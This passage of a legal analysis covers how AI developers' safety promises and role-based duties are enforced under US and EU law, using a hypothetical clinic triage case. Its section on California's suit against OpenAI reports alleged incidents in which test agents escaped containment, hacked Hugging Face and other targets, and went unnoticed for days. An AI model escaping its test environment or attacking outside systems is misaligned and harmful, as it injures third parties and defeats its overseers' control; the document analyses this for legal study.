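| Route | What the claimant must show | Who may sue | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception and unfair competition | A statement likely to mislead; private claimants must usually show a loss too | Public authorities, and in many states the people who lost money | Court orders, penalties, sometimes repayment |
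| Statements to investors | A false statement that matters to investors, often with intent or recklessness | The securities regulator, and people who traded the shares | Penalties, and damages for losses on the shares |
| Terms in a contract | The term and its breach | The government or customer that signed | Damages, termination or an order to comply |
| Evidence of reasonable care | Every element of negligence, with the promise as one piece of evidence | The injured person | Compensation |
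| Statutes on safety frameworks | Failure to publish a framework or to follow it, or false statements about it | The state's attorney general | Penalties |

Deception law has made privacy policies enforceable. In the late 1990s, no general American law required a website to have a privacy policy, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began to treat breaking one as a deceptive practice. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then shared it. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement order, rather than for breaking the original promise. Individual users cannot sue under the FTC Act.

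California's Unfair Competition Law goes further. It forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A public prosecutor who alleges fraud under it must show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, but does not have to prove intent or produce anyone who believed the statement. The law can cover a company's statements about its suppliers. After Nike publicly defended working conditions in its suppliers' factories, Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued over those statements. The California Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed in 2002, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. Kasky had sued on behalf of the general public, an option that California's voters abolished for private claimants in 2004. Private claimants must now have lost money or property themselves, and they can get court orders and repayment but not damages.

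European consumer law has a rule that fits voluntary commitments unusually well. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a trader misleads consumers if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in it. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to affect what an average consumer decides to buy. Since 2022, consumers harmed by such a practice have had a right to remedies, including compensation. But a patient whom a public health service sends to a website has not bought anything from M, and many of the promises made since 2023 would not count as verifiable.

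All of these laws apply more easily to descriptions of what a company does than to promises about what it will do. The statement "We monitor every test" is true or false on the day the company publishes it, but "We will monitor every test" is deceptive only if the company never meant to do so, or let people go on believing it after its practice had changed.

The law is stricter about what companies tell investors. Massey Energy told shareholders that it put safety first, and in 2010 an explosion at one of its West Virginia mines killed 29 people. Shareholders sued over the safety statements and settled for $265 million. The settlement compensated them for the fall in the share price, and the miners' families had to bring their own claims. Courts often dismiss general assurances as puffery, as a federal appeal court did in 2019 with the health insurer Cigna's statements about its ethics. The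 rules are stricter when a company sells shares to the public, because buyers can recover for an important misstatement in the registration document even if the company made it innocently. A developer preparing to go public therefore has good reason to describe its safety practices more carefully in that document than on its blog.

Governments can also write promises into contracts. Before Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement with the company that included security commitments. One was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. Bonta had bargaining power because OpenAI needed his approval. A government that buys AI services also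 has some. Under the federal False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly hides a failure to meet important terms may owe three times the government's loss, and a whistleblower can start the case. In 2022, the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to federal agencies.

Start-up I could in principle have made M's disclosure policy a term of their contract. It would then have had a claim against M, up to whatever cap the contract set. But a small customer is unlikely to get such a clause.

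The promise helps the patient directly only when it serves as evidence of reasonable care. M's policy suggests that M itself thought a careful developer would disclose serious weaknesses. American courts generally let juries hear about a company's internal rules, but breaking them is not automatically negligent. In a 2005 case about a fall in a darkened opera house, New York's highest court held that if a company's own rules demand more than reasonable care, breaking them is not even evidence of negligence. The patient would therefore have to show that reasonable care required disclosure, and that disclosure would have changed what happened that evening.

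### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, in the largest test so far of whether a developer must honor its public assurances. The claims are still allegations, though some of the underlying facts are undisputed.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents, which carry out tasks without a person approving each step. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI itself announced this on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face was a third party, since its loss had nothing to do with buying or using the models under test.

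California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* goes much further. Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. He says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. He alleges that similar intrusions have since been identified at other organisations, including into foreign government databases that held health information, and that agents also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", a figure that counts losses of control rather than attacks on outside organisations. He accuses OpenAI of refusing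 to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and of answering subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public material and redacted letters.

The first legal theory is deception. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured customers and the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. If he can prove that, the assurances were false descriptions of current practice, the kind of claim deception law handles best. Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words. A court could accept as true a statement that the company "uses" secure environments, even though one of them failed. But a claim of constant oversight would be much harder to defend if nobody noticed the escape for days.

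The second theory, public nuisance, does not depend on any promise. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air, and California law lets public officials ask a court to end it. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments. This theory fits Hugging Face better than the first does, because a break-in can harm a company whether or not it believed OpenAI's statements.

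American courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeal court held former makers of lead paint liable for promoting it for use in homes while knowing of the danger, and the companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, declining to extend nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. California's case against OpenAI is stronger than Oklahoma's in one respect, because OpenAI was running the tests itself and had not sold the models to someone who misused them. That is closer to the traditional case of a factory whose fumes drift over a town. OpenAI can reply that break-ins at particular organisations harm those organisations and not a right shared by everyone, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

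Bonta wants an order to stop the unfair practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). According to Boone, he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would come to at most $200,000 per defendant, a very small sum for OpenAI. Counting misleading statements could produce a far larger sum. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted the misleading communications one by one.

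Repayment will probably do little for Hugging Face. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it generally covers money the defendant obtained through the unlawful practice, and OpenAI never received the money spent cleaning up after the break-in. Hugging Face would need its own claim to recover that cost. People who say the same incident harmed them have brought a private class action. An order that changes how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than any money, because OpenAI would then face sanctions for breaking it, as Facebook did.

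OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that the company had published technical and independent reports since the incident, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Other developers' models also escaped tests in 2026. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that METR, the testing non-profit, has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models during tests. This somewhat weakens Bonta's suggestion that OpenAI's internal culture was to blame. It is a poor answer to the charge of deception, however, because sharing a problem with other laboratories does not excuse a laboratory for telling the public that it has the problem under control.

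*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the case as a test of whether developers' safeguards are adequate, but the court may not decide that question. It could rule that OpenAI misled people without deciding how good its safeguards should have been, or the parties could settle before any ruling. The press had reported no ruling by early December. The latest public development was a newsletter on 22 November in which Bonta repeated his accusation that OpenAI had put growth and speed before safety (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

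### Statutes that require a framework

Deception law covers only what a company has chosen to say. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes some disclosures mandatory. It has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a developer must write a safety framework, publish it, and comply with it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, when it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain why as far as it can. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material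 change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The caption of Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. However, the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices, which lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes.

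New York's RAISE Act does much the same. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's text more closely, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and again only the attorney general can seek them. The amendments removed a provision that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Both acts also require developers to report serious incidents.

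These laws address two of the problems with ordinary promises by making the framework legally binding while it is in force and preventing the company from revising it secretly. But the company can still change the framework openly. Under SB 53, a developer can drop a promise to pause training if it publishes the change and gives a reason, and no official has to approve the reason.

The laws may also face constitutional challenges. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj describes xAI's federal lawsuit against a separate California act, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the act violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak and the Fifth by taking its trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries and did not sue. Sokhansanj thinks opponents could use the same arguments against other transparency laws.

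### Does enforcement punish the companies that promise most?

Suppose one developer promises to test its models for ten dangers but tests for seven, while a competitor promises nothing and tests for two. Only the first has made a false statement, so it alone risks liability under deception law, even though it is the more careful of the two. Lawyers at both companies will then advise them to write "we aim to" and "where appropriate", and the public will learn less than before.

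The worry applies to candid warnings as well as to promises. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), quotes at length from the companies' statements about the dangers of AI, including Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic incident might be too large for the insurance industry to cover. The groups cite these warnings as evidence that the companies know they cannot control what they are building. If that argument succeeds, executives at every AI company will have a reason to sound less worried in public than they are.

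The objection is partly easy to answer, because the first developer could have truthfully said that it tested for seven dangers and still looked better than its competitor. Customers also need a way to tell a developer that tests for ten dangers from one that only claims to, and without enforcement a developer risks nothing by making the claim falsely. The objection is stronger when a claimant uses an ambitious internal policy as evidence of negligence, because a company may then be worse off for trying to do more than the law required. New York's rule in the opera house case protects companies from that.

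A statutory minimum also partly answers the objection. Under SB 53, the silent competitor must publish a framework too if it is large enough, so it can no longer gain by saying nothing. It can still gain by being vague, because the act tells developers which subjects to cover but sets no thresholds and requires no particular test. A cautious, general framework is therefore easier to comply with than one that commits the developer to specific numbers. Legislators could reduce that advantage by fixing some of the content themselves, as New York's first version did with its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

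### What is left for people harmed downstream

This does little to help the patient obtain the €1,000,000. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a model that evades control, or a model that carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Poor advice about an infection does not qualify, even if the same fault misdirects a thousand patients in separate incidents.

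Start-up I and clinic C published no safety promises, so there are none to enforce against them. If a state attorney general won a deception case against M, the penalties would go to public funds.

The state lawsuits over ChatGPT come closer to ordinary injuries. Boone reports that at least eight states have sued OpenAI over its chatbot, with allegations that include dangerous medical advice. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes the case Florida filed in June, which combines claims of deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. Florida seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. OpenAI offers ChatGPT directly to the public, so Florida can compare what the company said about the product with what the product did. But in the clinic case, the promise and the product came from different companies,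 and the patient had seen no statement from any of them except the advice.

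## Dividing regulatory duties by role

M's voluntary promise to disclose serious weaknesses gave the patient almost nothing to enforce. In the European Union, however, the AI Act also requires M to explain its model's limitations to companies that build on it. The Act assigns each company in a value chain a legal role, with duties that legislators thought a company in that position could carry out.

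A developer can test its model on thousands of medical questions, but only the clinic using the model can make its nurses read the answers. The clinic, in turn, depends on the developer to retrain the model. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, gives four grounds for dividing duties between them. A company should have to do more if it has more control over how the system works or how people use it, if it can better foresee the harm, if it profits more, and if it has more of the expertise and access needed to prevent the harm. To make a system accurate, for example, the developer trains a sound model and discloses its known limits, the integrator tests it for the intended application, and the deployer monitors how it performs in use.

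These grounds can point to different companies. M foresaw that its model would underrate unusual infections and had the most expertise to correct this, but only clinic C controlled whether a nurse checked the model's advice. Teichmann's grounds are therefore more useful for assigning tasks in advance than for deciding who should answer for an injury when several companies have neglected their tasks.

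### Five roles under the AI Act

The Act regulates models and systems separately. BSA, a trade group for software companies, compares a model to an engine and a system to the whole car. Start-up I's triage assistant is a system because the start-up added an interface and instructions to M's model.

| Legal role | Who holds it | Main duties | In the clinic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | A company that develops a model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | M |
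| Provider of a high-risk system | A company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name | Manage risks, test and document the system, design it for human oversight, assess its conformity with the Act, monitor it after sale | I |
| Importer | An EU company that brings a foreign company's system onto the EU market | Check that the provider has done the assessment and the paperwork | Nobody, unless I is outside the EU |
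| Distributor | Any other company that makes the system available in the EU | Check the conformity marking and instructions, hold back a system it has reason to doubt | Nobody, unless I uses a reseller |
| Deployer | An organisation that uses the system in its professional activity | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months | C |

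Most duties concerning AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU product laws. It can also be high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and essential services.

I's assistant is probably high-risk as a medical device, since software that informs treatment decisions generally needs an outside assessment. It may also count as an emergency triage system, which Annex III lists. I could not avoid the high-risk classification by telling clinics to have a nurse check the advice. The law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 says that the intended purpose determines the classification and human involvement does not change it.

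### The timetable since July 2026

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product law, such as medical devices. If I's assistant falls into both categories, the earlier date would apply on a literal reading.

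Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If I launches its assistant in 2026 and does not significantly change its design, it may never have to meet the requirements. This gives I a reason not to improve the assistant. The Omnibus does not settle whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

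The Commission can also limit some of the duties, including those on cooperation between companies, for medical devices and similar products where existing product law protects people equally well. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

The Omnibus did not postpone the model provider's duties, which have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, M may therefore already have legal duties about what it tells I, but the high-risk duties of I and C have not begun.

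### What a model provider must tell companies downstream

Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that intend to build on it enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to comply with the Act themselves. It must keep this information up to date. Annex XII requires the information to cover at least the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its release date, architecture and size, the inputs it accepts, its licence, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of the training data.

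Teichmann likens this documentation to model cards, in which developers summarize a model's performance and known failures. But Annex XII does not list test results or known failures. I's argument that M should have disclosed its findings about infections would therefore have to rely on the general duty to explain limitations. M could reply that it had warned against medical use without professional review, but that seems a poor answer because a warning about all medical use did not tell I which cases to test.

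### How a company becomes a provider

A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else made. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 25* sets out three ways this can happen.

The simplest way for C to become the provider would be to put its own name on I's assistant, though the two companies could agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.

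A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos. These changes probably make the retailer the provider. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the system to all its vacancies, retrains it on recent applications or lowers the score needed for the shortlist. Much depends on which changes the vendor anticipated in its original assessment.

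The third way is to repurpose a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. A company does this if it turns a general chatbot into a tool for filtering job applicants, even if it does not change the underlying model.

In all three cases, the original company stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Since the Omnibus, this help has explicitly included supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing where relevant.

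Under Article 25(4), anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system must make a written agreement with the system's provider about the information and help the provider needs. The Omnibus added AI models to this list by name. It also introduced fines for breaching either cooperation duty. For large companies, these can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

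A different test decides when a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, quoted by PYMNTS, limit this to modifications that significantly change the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission will generally presume such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the same figure as a firm cut-off. A modifier that exceeds it has to document only its modification.

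### The clinic case, with one fact changed at a time

Suppose first that all of these duties already applied when the patient used the assistant. M would probably have breached its duty to explain the model's limitations. I's risk management would have had to consider unusual illnesses and whether I's instruction to keep questions short made mistakes more likely. C would have had to follow I's instructions, which required a nurse to check every piece of advice. Dividing the duties by role would thus show fairly clearly what each company did wrong.

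The Act is less clear about the new model version that M introduced three weeks before the incident. If I's conformity assessment had provided for such updates, the change might count as routine. If not, it could be a substantial modification that required a new assessment. Read literally, Article 25 might then make M the provider of the whole assistant, because M made the change. Legislators can hardly have intended this, but the Article does not specifically address changes made through a hosted model.

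Now suppose that I trains the model further. Say M's model has 100 billion parameters and M trained it on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so M used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴. If I trains the model on another 50 million tokens from past cases, it uses about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 1/200,000 of what M used. This is far below the threshold, even though training on this scale can noticeably change the medical advice a model gives.

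I remains the provider of the assistant, so it still has to test the modified model as part of its own product. But suppose a specialist firm had done the training and sold the result to I. That firm would not be the provider of a model, because its training was below the compute threshold, and it would not be the provider of the assistant either. Its main duty under the Act would be to make the written agreement with I. The threshold spares small modifiers a lot of paperwork, but it also means nobody has to document their changes under Article 53.

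Next, suppose that M did not train the model this way, but its terms forbid using the model to decide the order in which emergency patients see a doctor. C starts using I's assistant for this in its waiting room, although I's assessment covered only advising people at home. C has changed the assistant's intended purpose and has probably become its provider, with all the duties that brings. M's ban does not affect this outcome. C's managers do not know whose model the assistant uses, so they will learn of the ban only if I passes it on.

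Finally, suppose that M is outside the EU and I downloaded an open-weight version of its model. The Act still applies to M if it supplies the model in the EU, even free of charge. But M does not have to give I the Annex XII documentation or appoint an EU representative if it uses a genuinely open-source licence and publishes the required technical details, and if the model is not so capable that the Act treats it as a systemic risk. I would then have to rely on its own tests and what M had published, though M could no longer replace the model without I's involvement.

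Article 25(4) fits this situation badly. Its open-source exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so I and M would apparently still need a written agreement, even though M may not know that I has downloaded anything. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, an upstream developer keeps its model duties unless it explicitly excludes distribution in the EU, which M might prefer to do. If I then puts the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the guidelines treat I as the model's provider. A start-up could therefore have to document the training of a model it did not help make.

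### The case for matching duties to roles

BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* makes the industry's case that companies should have duties they can carry out with the information they have, and that customers are safer when the company best placed to notice a risk must deal with it. Privacy laws in many countries already distinguish between a company that decides how to use personal data and one that processes the data on its behalf.

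The argument about customers' safety is more persuasive. If M, I and C all had to assess how nurses would use the assistant, M would probably write something generic and C might rely on it. If the duty clearly belongs to C, C's managers have less excuse for ignoring what happens on busy evenings.

BSA's members have an interest in narrow duties, and the paper largely treats the current gaps in companies' knowledge as given. Cobbe and colleagues argued that large suppliers could learn more about downstream uses if they had to. A law that required companies to address only the risks they already knew about would give them a reason not to look for others. The AI Act avoids part of this problem by requiring companies to share information, so much depends on whether those requirements work.

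### Integrators that cannot get the information

An integrator such as company I has the longest list of duties in the chain but may lack the knowledge to fulfil them. Engler and Renda saw this difficulty early, criticising the Commission's original 2021 proposal for assuming a linear chain in which one company places the system on the market and answers for its compliance.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, examines whether mandatory written agreements can solve the problem. Taken literally, Article 25(4) requires the system's provider to make one with each supplier. But if company I bought access to M's model through a cloud platform, it might have no contract with M and might not know who supplied M. CERRE (2025), the Brussels think tank that published Schnurr's papers, had already warned that the Act barely addresses such platforms.

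Schnurr recommends passing information along the chain instead. The integrator (I) would ask the cloud platform, which would ask M. This is more practical because it uses existing contracts and does not require the integrator to identify every company upstream. However, Schnurr would apply Article 25(4) only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the system's provider concerning that system, so M would be exempt whenever a platform stood between them. The platform could pass on only what M chose or had contracted to provide. M would still have its separate duty under Article 53, but that covers less than a careful integrator would want to know.

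Suppliers have legitimate reasons to resist some requests. They may have thousands of customers, and the Act protects their trade secrets. Schnurr suggests that a supplier could show the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted outside body, though the Act alone does not currently provide for this. In the clinic case, M would have little reason to insist on such secrecy. M could have told I what it needed to know, that the model underrated certain infections, without revealing how it had trained the model. Schnurr's papers appeared in a series whose supporters included Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which is relevant when assessing the proposals to limit suppliers' duties.

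### Agents and chains of systems

The Act assigns roles on the assumption that somebody decides in advance what a system is for and which parts it contains. But an AI agent may choose some of the parts while it is working. Schnurr describes agents that call search engines and other companies' web services to collect information or carry out actions. A provider can hardly sign an agreement with the company running a service that its agent has only just found, and that company may not know that its service has become part of a high-risk system.

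An agent may also end up in a high-risk use that nobody chose. If a company gives a general-purpose agent access to all its files and asks it to help with staffing, the agent might start comparing employees for promotion. Schnurr thinks the rule on repurposing suits such cases badly, since the purpose emerges from the agent's behaviour. One reasonable solution would be to make the company that gives an agent access to data and tools responsible for limiting that access, which it could do without predicting every step the agent takes.

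That solution would not help when each system stays within its limits but the combination becomes dangerous. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates the risk of surgery, and a ward monitor uses this score to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first vendor then releases a planned update that makes its system more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the scores mean, so the ward monitor may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification. Only the hospital can readily see the whole arrangement, but as a deployer it has far fewer duties than the vendors.

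### When terms of use move the duties

If a provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, it does not have to help a company that repurposes the system. Suppose C had used M's general chatbot for triage instead of I's assistant, and M's terms forbade this. C would have become the provider of a high-risk system but would have had no right under this rule to M's documentation or to access for testing.

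The exemption makes sense for a developer that wants to stay out of medicine. But M could put the ban in its standard terms and keep selling to companies it knows make health products. Schnurr notes that Article 25(4) has no such exemption for component suppliers, and proposes one for those that clearly rule out high-risk uses. They would lose it if they were in a contract concerning the high-risk system and had marketed their product for that use, or had known of the use and accepted it. That seems a fair compromise, and M would have trouble relying on a ban under it, because M knew from I's sign-up what I made. But this is only a proposal, and the Act does not settle what effect a ban has under Article 25(4).

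### Colorado's two roles

Colorado has tried a simpler division between developers and deployers. Its 2024 AI Act required both to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how AI systems treat people. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the state postponed the act from February to June 2026 and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cautioned that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

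The replacement covers automated tools that make or materially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. Developers and deployers must document and communicate the categories of training data, the system's limitations and the inputs behind a decision, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. But DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. A company might therefore comply with this law by accurately describing a tool's weaknesses without correcting them, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

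Colorado's law has only two roles, so it avoids some of the EU's difficult boundaries between roles, but it offers less to an integrator that depends on someone else's general-purpose model. The law bases responsibility on intended use, which would help a developer that had never offered its model for the decision in question.

Colorado is stricter than the EU about contracts in one respect. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the new law voids clauses that shift liability for a company's own discriminatory acts to another company. A large supplier therefore cannot use its standard terms to make a small customer pay for the supplier's discrimination. The EU's Article 25 contains no equivalent ban.

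### A breach does not pay the patient

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's new AI law, and Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026) confirms that injured people have no right to sue under it. The EU's AI Act lets anyone complain to the authority that supervises AI products, but that authority cannot award the patient €1,000,000.

Teichmann accepts that fines do not compensate victims, and expects liability law to do so. This includes the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a breach of the AI Act had caused an injury, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. That leaves the EU's product liability rules and each country's negligence law.

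A breach of the AI Act could still be useful evidence in such a claim, because it would show what the law expected of each company. But the patient who used the assistant in 2026 could cite only company M's duties, because company C did not yet have a duty under the Act to follow company I's instructions, and company I did not yet have to test its assistant to the standard for high-risk systems.

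## Defect: when AI is treated as a product

Product liability offers the patient in the clinic case a claim even if no one broke a duty. It is a form of strict liability, so the central question is whether a defective product caused the injury. However, whether a product counts as defective often depends partly on how much care its maker took.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

American law distinguishes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, like a single cracked bottle. It has a design defect if the design makes every copy unreasonably dangerous. It has a warning defect if the maker left out instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

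Suppose one of developer M's servers loads a damaged copy of its model, which then tells patients with chest pain to go for a run. That is a manufacturing defect. Such defects will be rare because copies of software are normally identical. The model's tendency to underrate unusual infections could only be a design defect, because every copy has it. M's failure to warn about that tendency could be a warning defect.

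A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was. For design defects, many American courts weigh the product's risks against its benefits and expect the claimant to point to a reasonable alternative design. Others ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Weighing risks and benefits is close to negligence because the court judges whether the maker should have chosen a different design. The patient would need an expert to explain what M could have done, such as training the model on more unusual cases, and to show that this would not have made its other answers worse.

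Under European Union law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people may rightly expect or than the law demands. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) notes that legislators were reluctant to add narrower categories to this single definition. It can therefore apply to any product, but companies and victims will often have to wait for a court to decide what it means.

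### Why makers are liable to strangers

Judge Cardozo decided *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* in 1916, twelve years before he rejected the warehouse owner's claim against the water company. A driver was hurt when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company. Cardozo held that Buick owed the driver reasonable care even though they had no contract, and that it could not rely on its supplier to inspect the wheel. In 1963 California's highest court went further and made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. The EU adopted a similar rule in 1985.

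The usual justification for product liability is that the maker chooses the design and can spread the cost of accidents through the price, whereas the injured person can seldom inspect the product or bargain over it. This reasoning suits an AI value chain well, since the patient has no contract with M, start-up I or clinic C. But product liability applies to I only if its triage assistant is a product, and it usually applies to M only if M's model is a component of that product. *Product Liability Law and AI* (2024) argues that the rules assume physical objects moving along orderly, linear chains, which may not hold for AI.

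### Software under the EU's new Directive

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted the *Directive on liability for defective products* in October 2024. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the same date. The 1985 rules continue to cover older products.

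Member states must write the Directive into national law by the same date, and many are likely to be late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third had published even a draft bill. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, from the same month, found that many states had made little progress. Delay matters to victims because a private party generally cannot enforce a directive against another private party until it is part of national law. Until then, judges must interpret existing national law as closely to the Directive as that law's wording allows.

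The Directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It also covers products that a business supplies free of charge. India's consumer law excludes free services, so it may not cover people harmed by a free chatbot, according to *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026).

Information is not a product under the Directive. This follows a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that an Austrian newspaper, *Krone*, was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. AI companies could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too, as MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* anticipates.

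The European Law Institute proposes a sensible limit to this defence. If a social media platform only displays a user's faulty horseradish recipe, its position is like the newspaper's. If its AI system composes the recipe, or has learned to pick out the recipes with the longest treatment times, the harm comes from how the software works, and the defence should fail. On that view, I could not avoid liability by calling the assistant's advice "information".

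Services are harder to classify, because the Directive covers software supplied as a service but not services as such. The Institute would decide by asking who is really using the software, considering who chose it for the task, who decides when to run it, who enters the data and who checks the result. A person who photographs a mole with a skin-cancer app is using a product. A patient whose hospital runs scans through a cancer detector is receiving a service from the hospital, although the detector still counts as its developer's product.

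I's position is therefore much the same whether the patient or C counts as the user. C may escape liability if it was only using I's product to provide care. But a hospital that builds its own tool could be liable as its manufacturer, by analogy with a Court of Justice ruling that applied product liability to a fluid a Danish hospital had made for flushing a donated kidney. The Institute warns that the Court may not extend that ruling to software closely interwoven with a service.

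### The companies a victim can claim against

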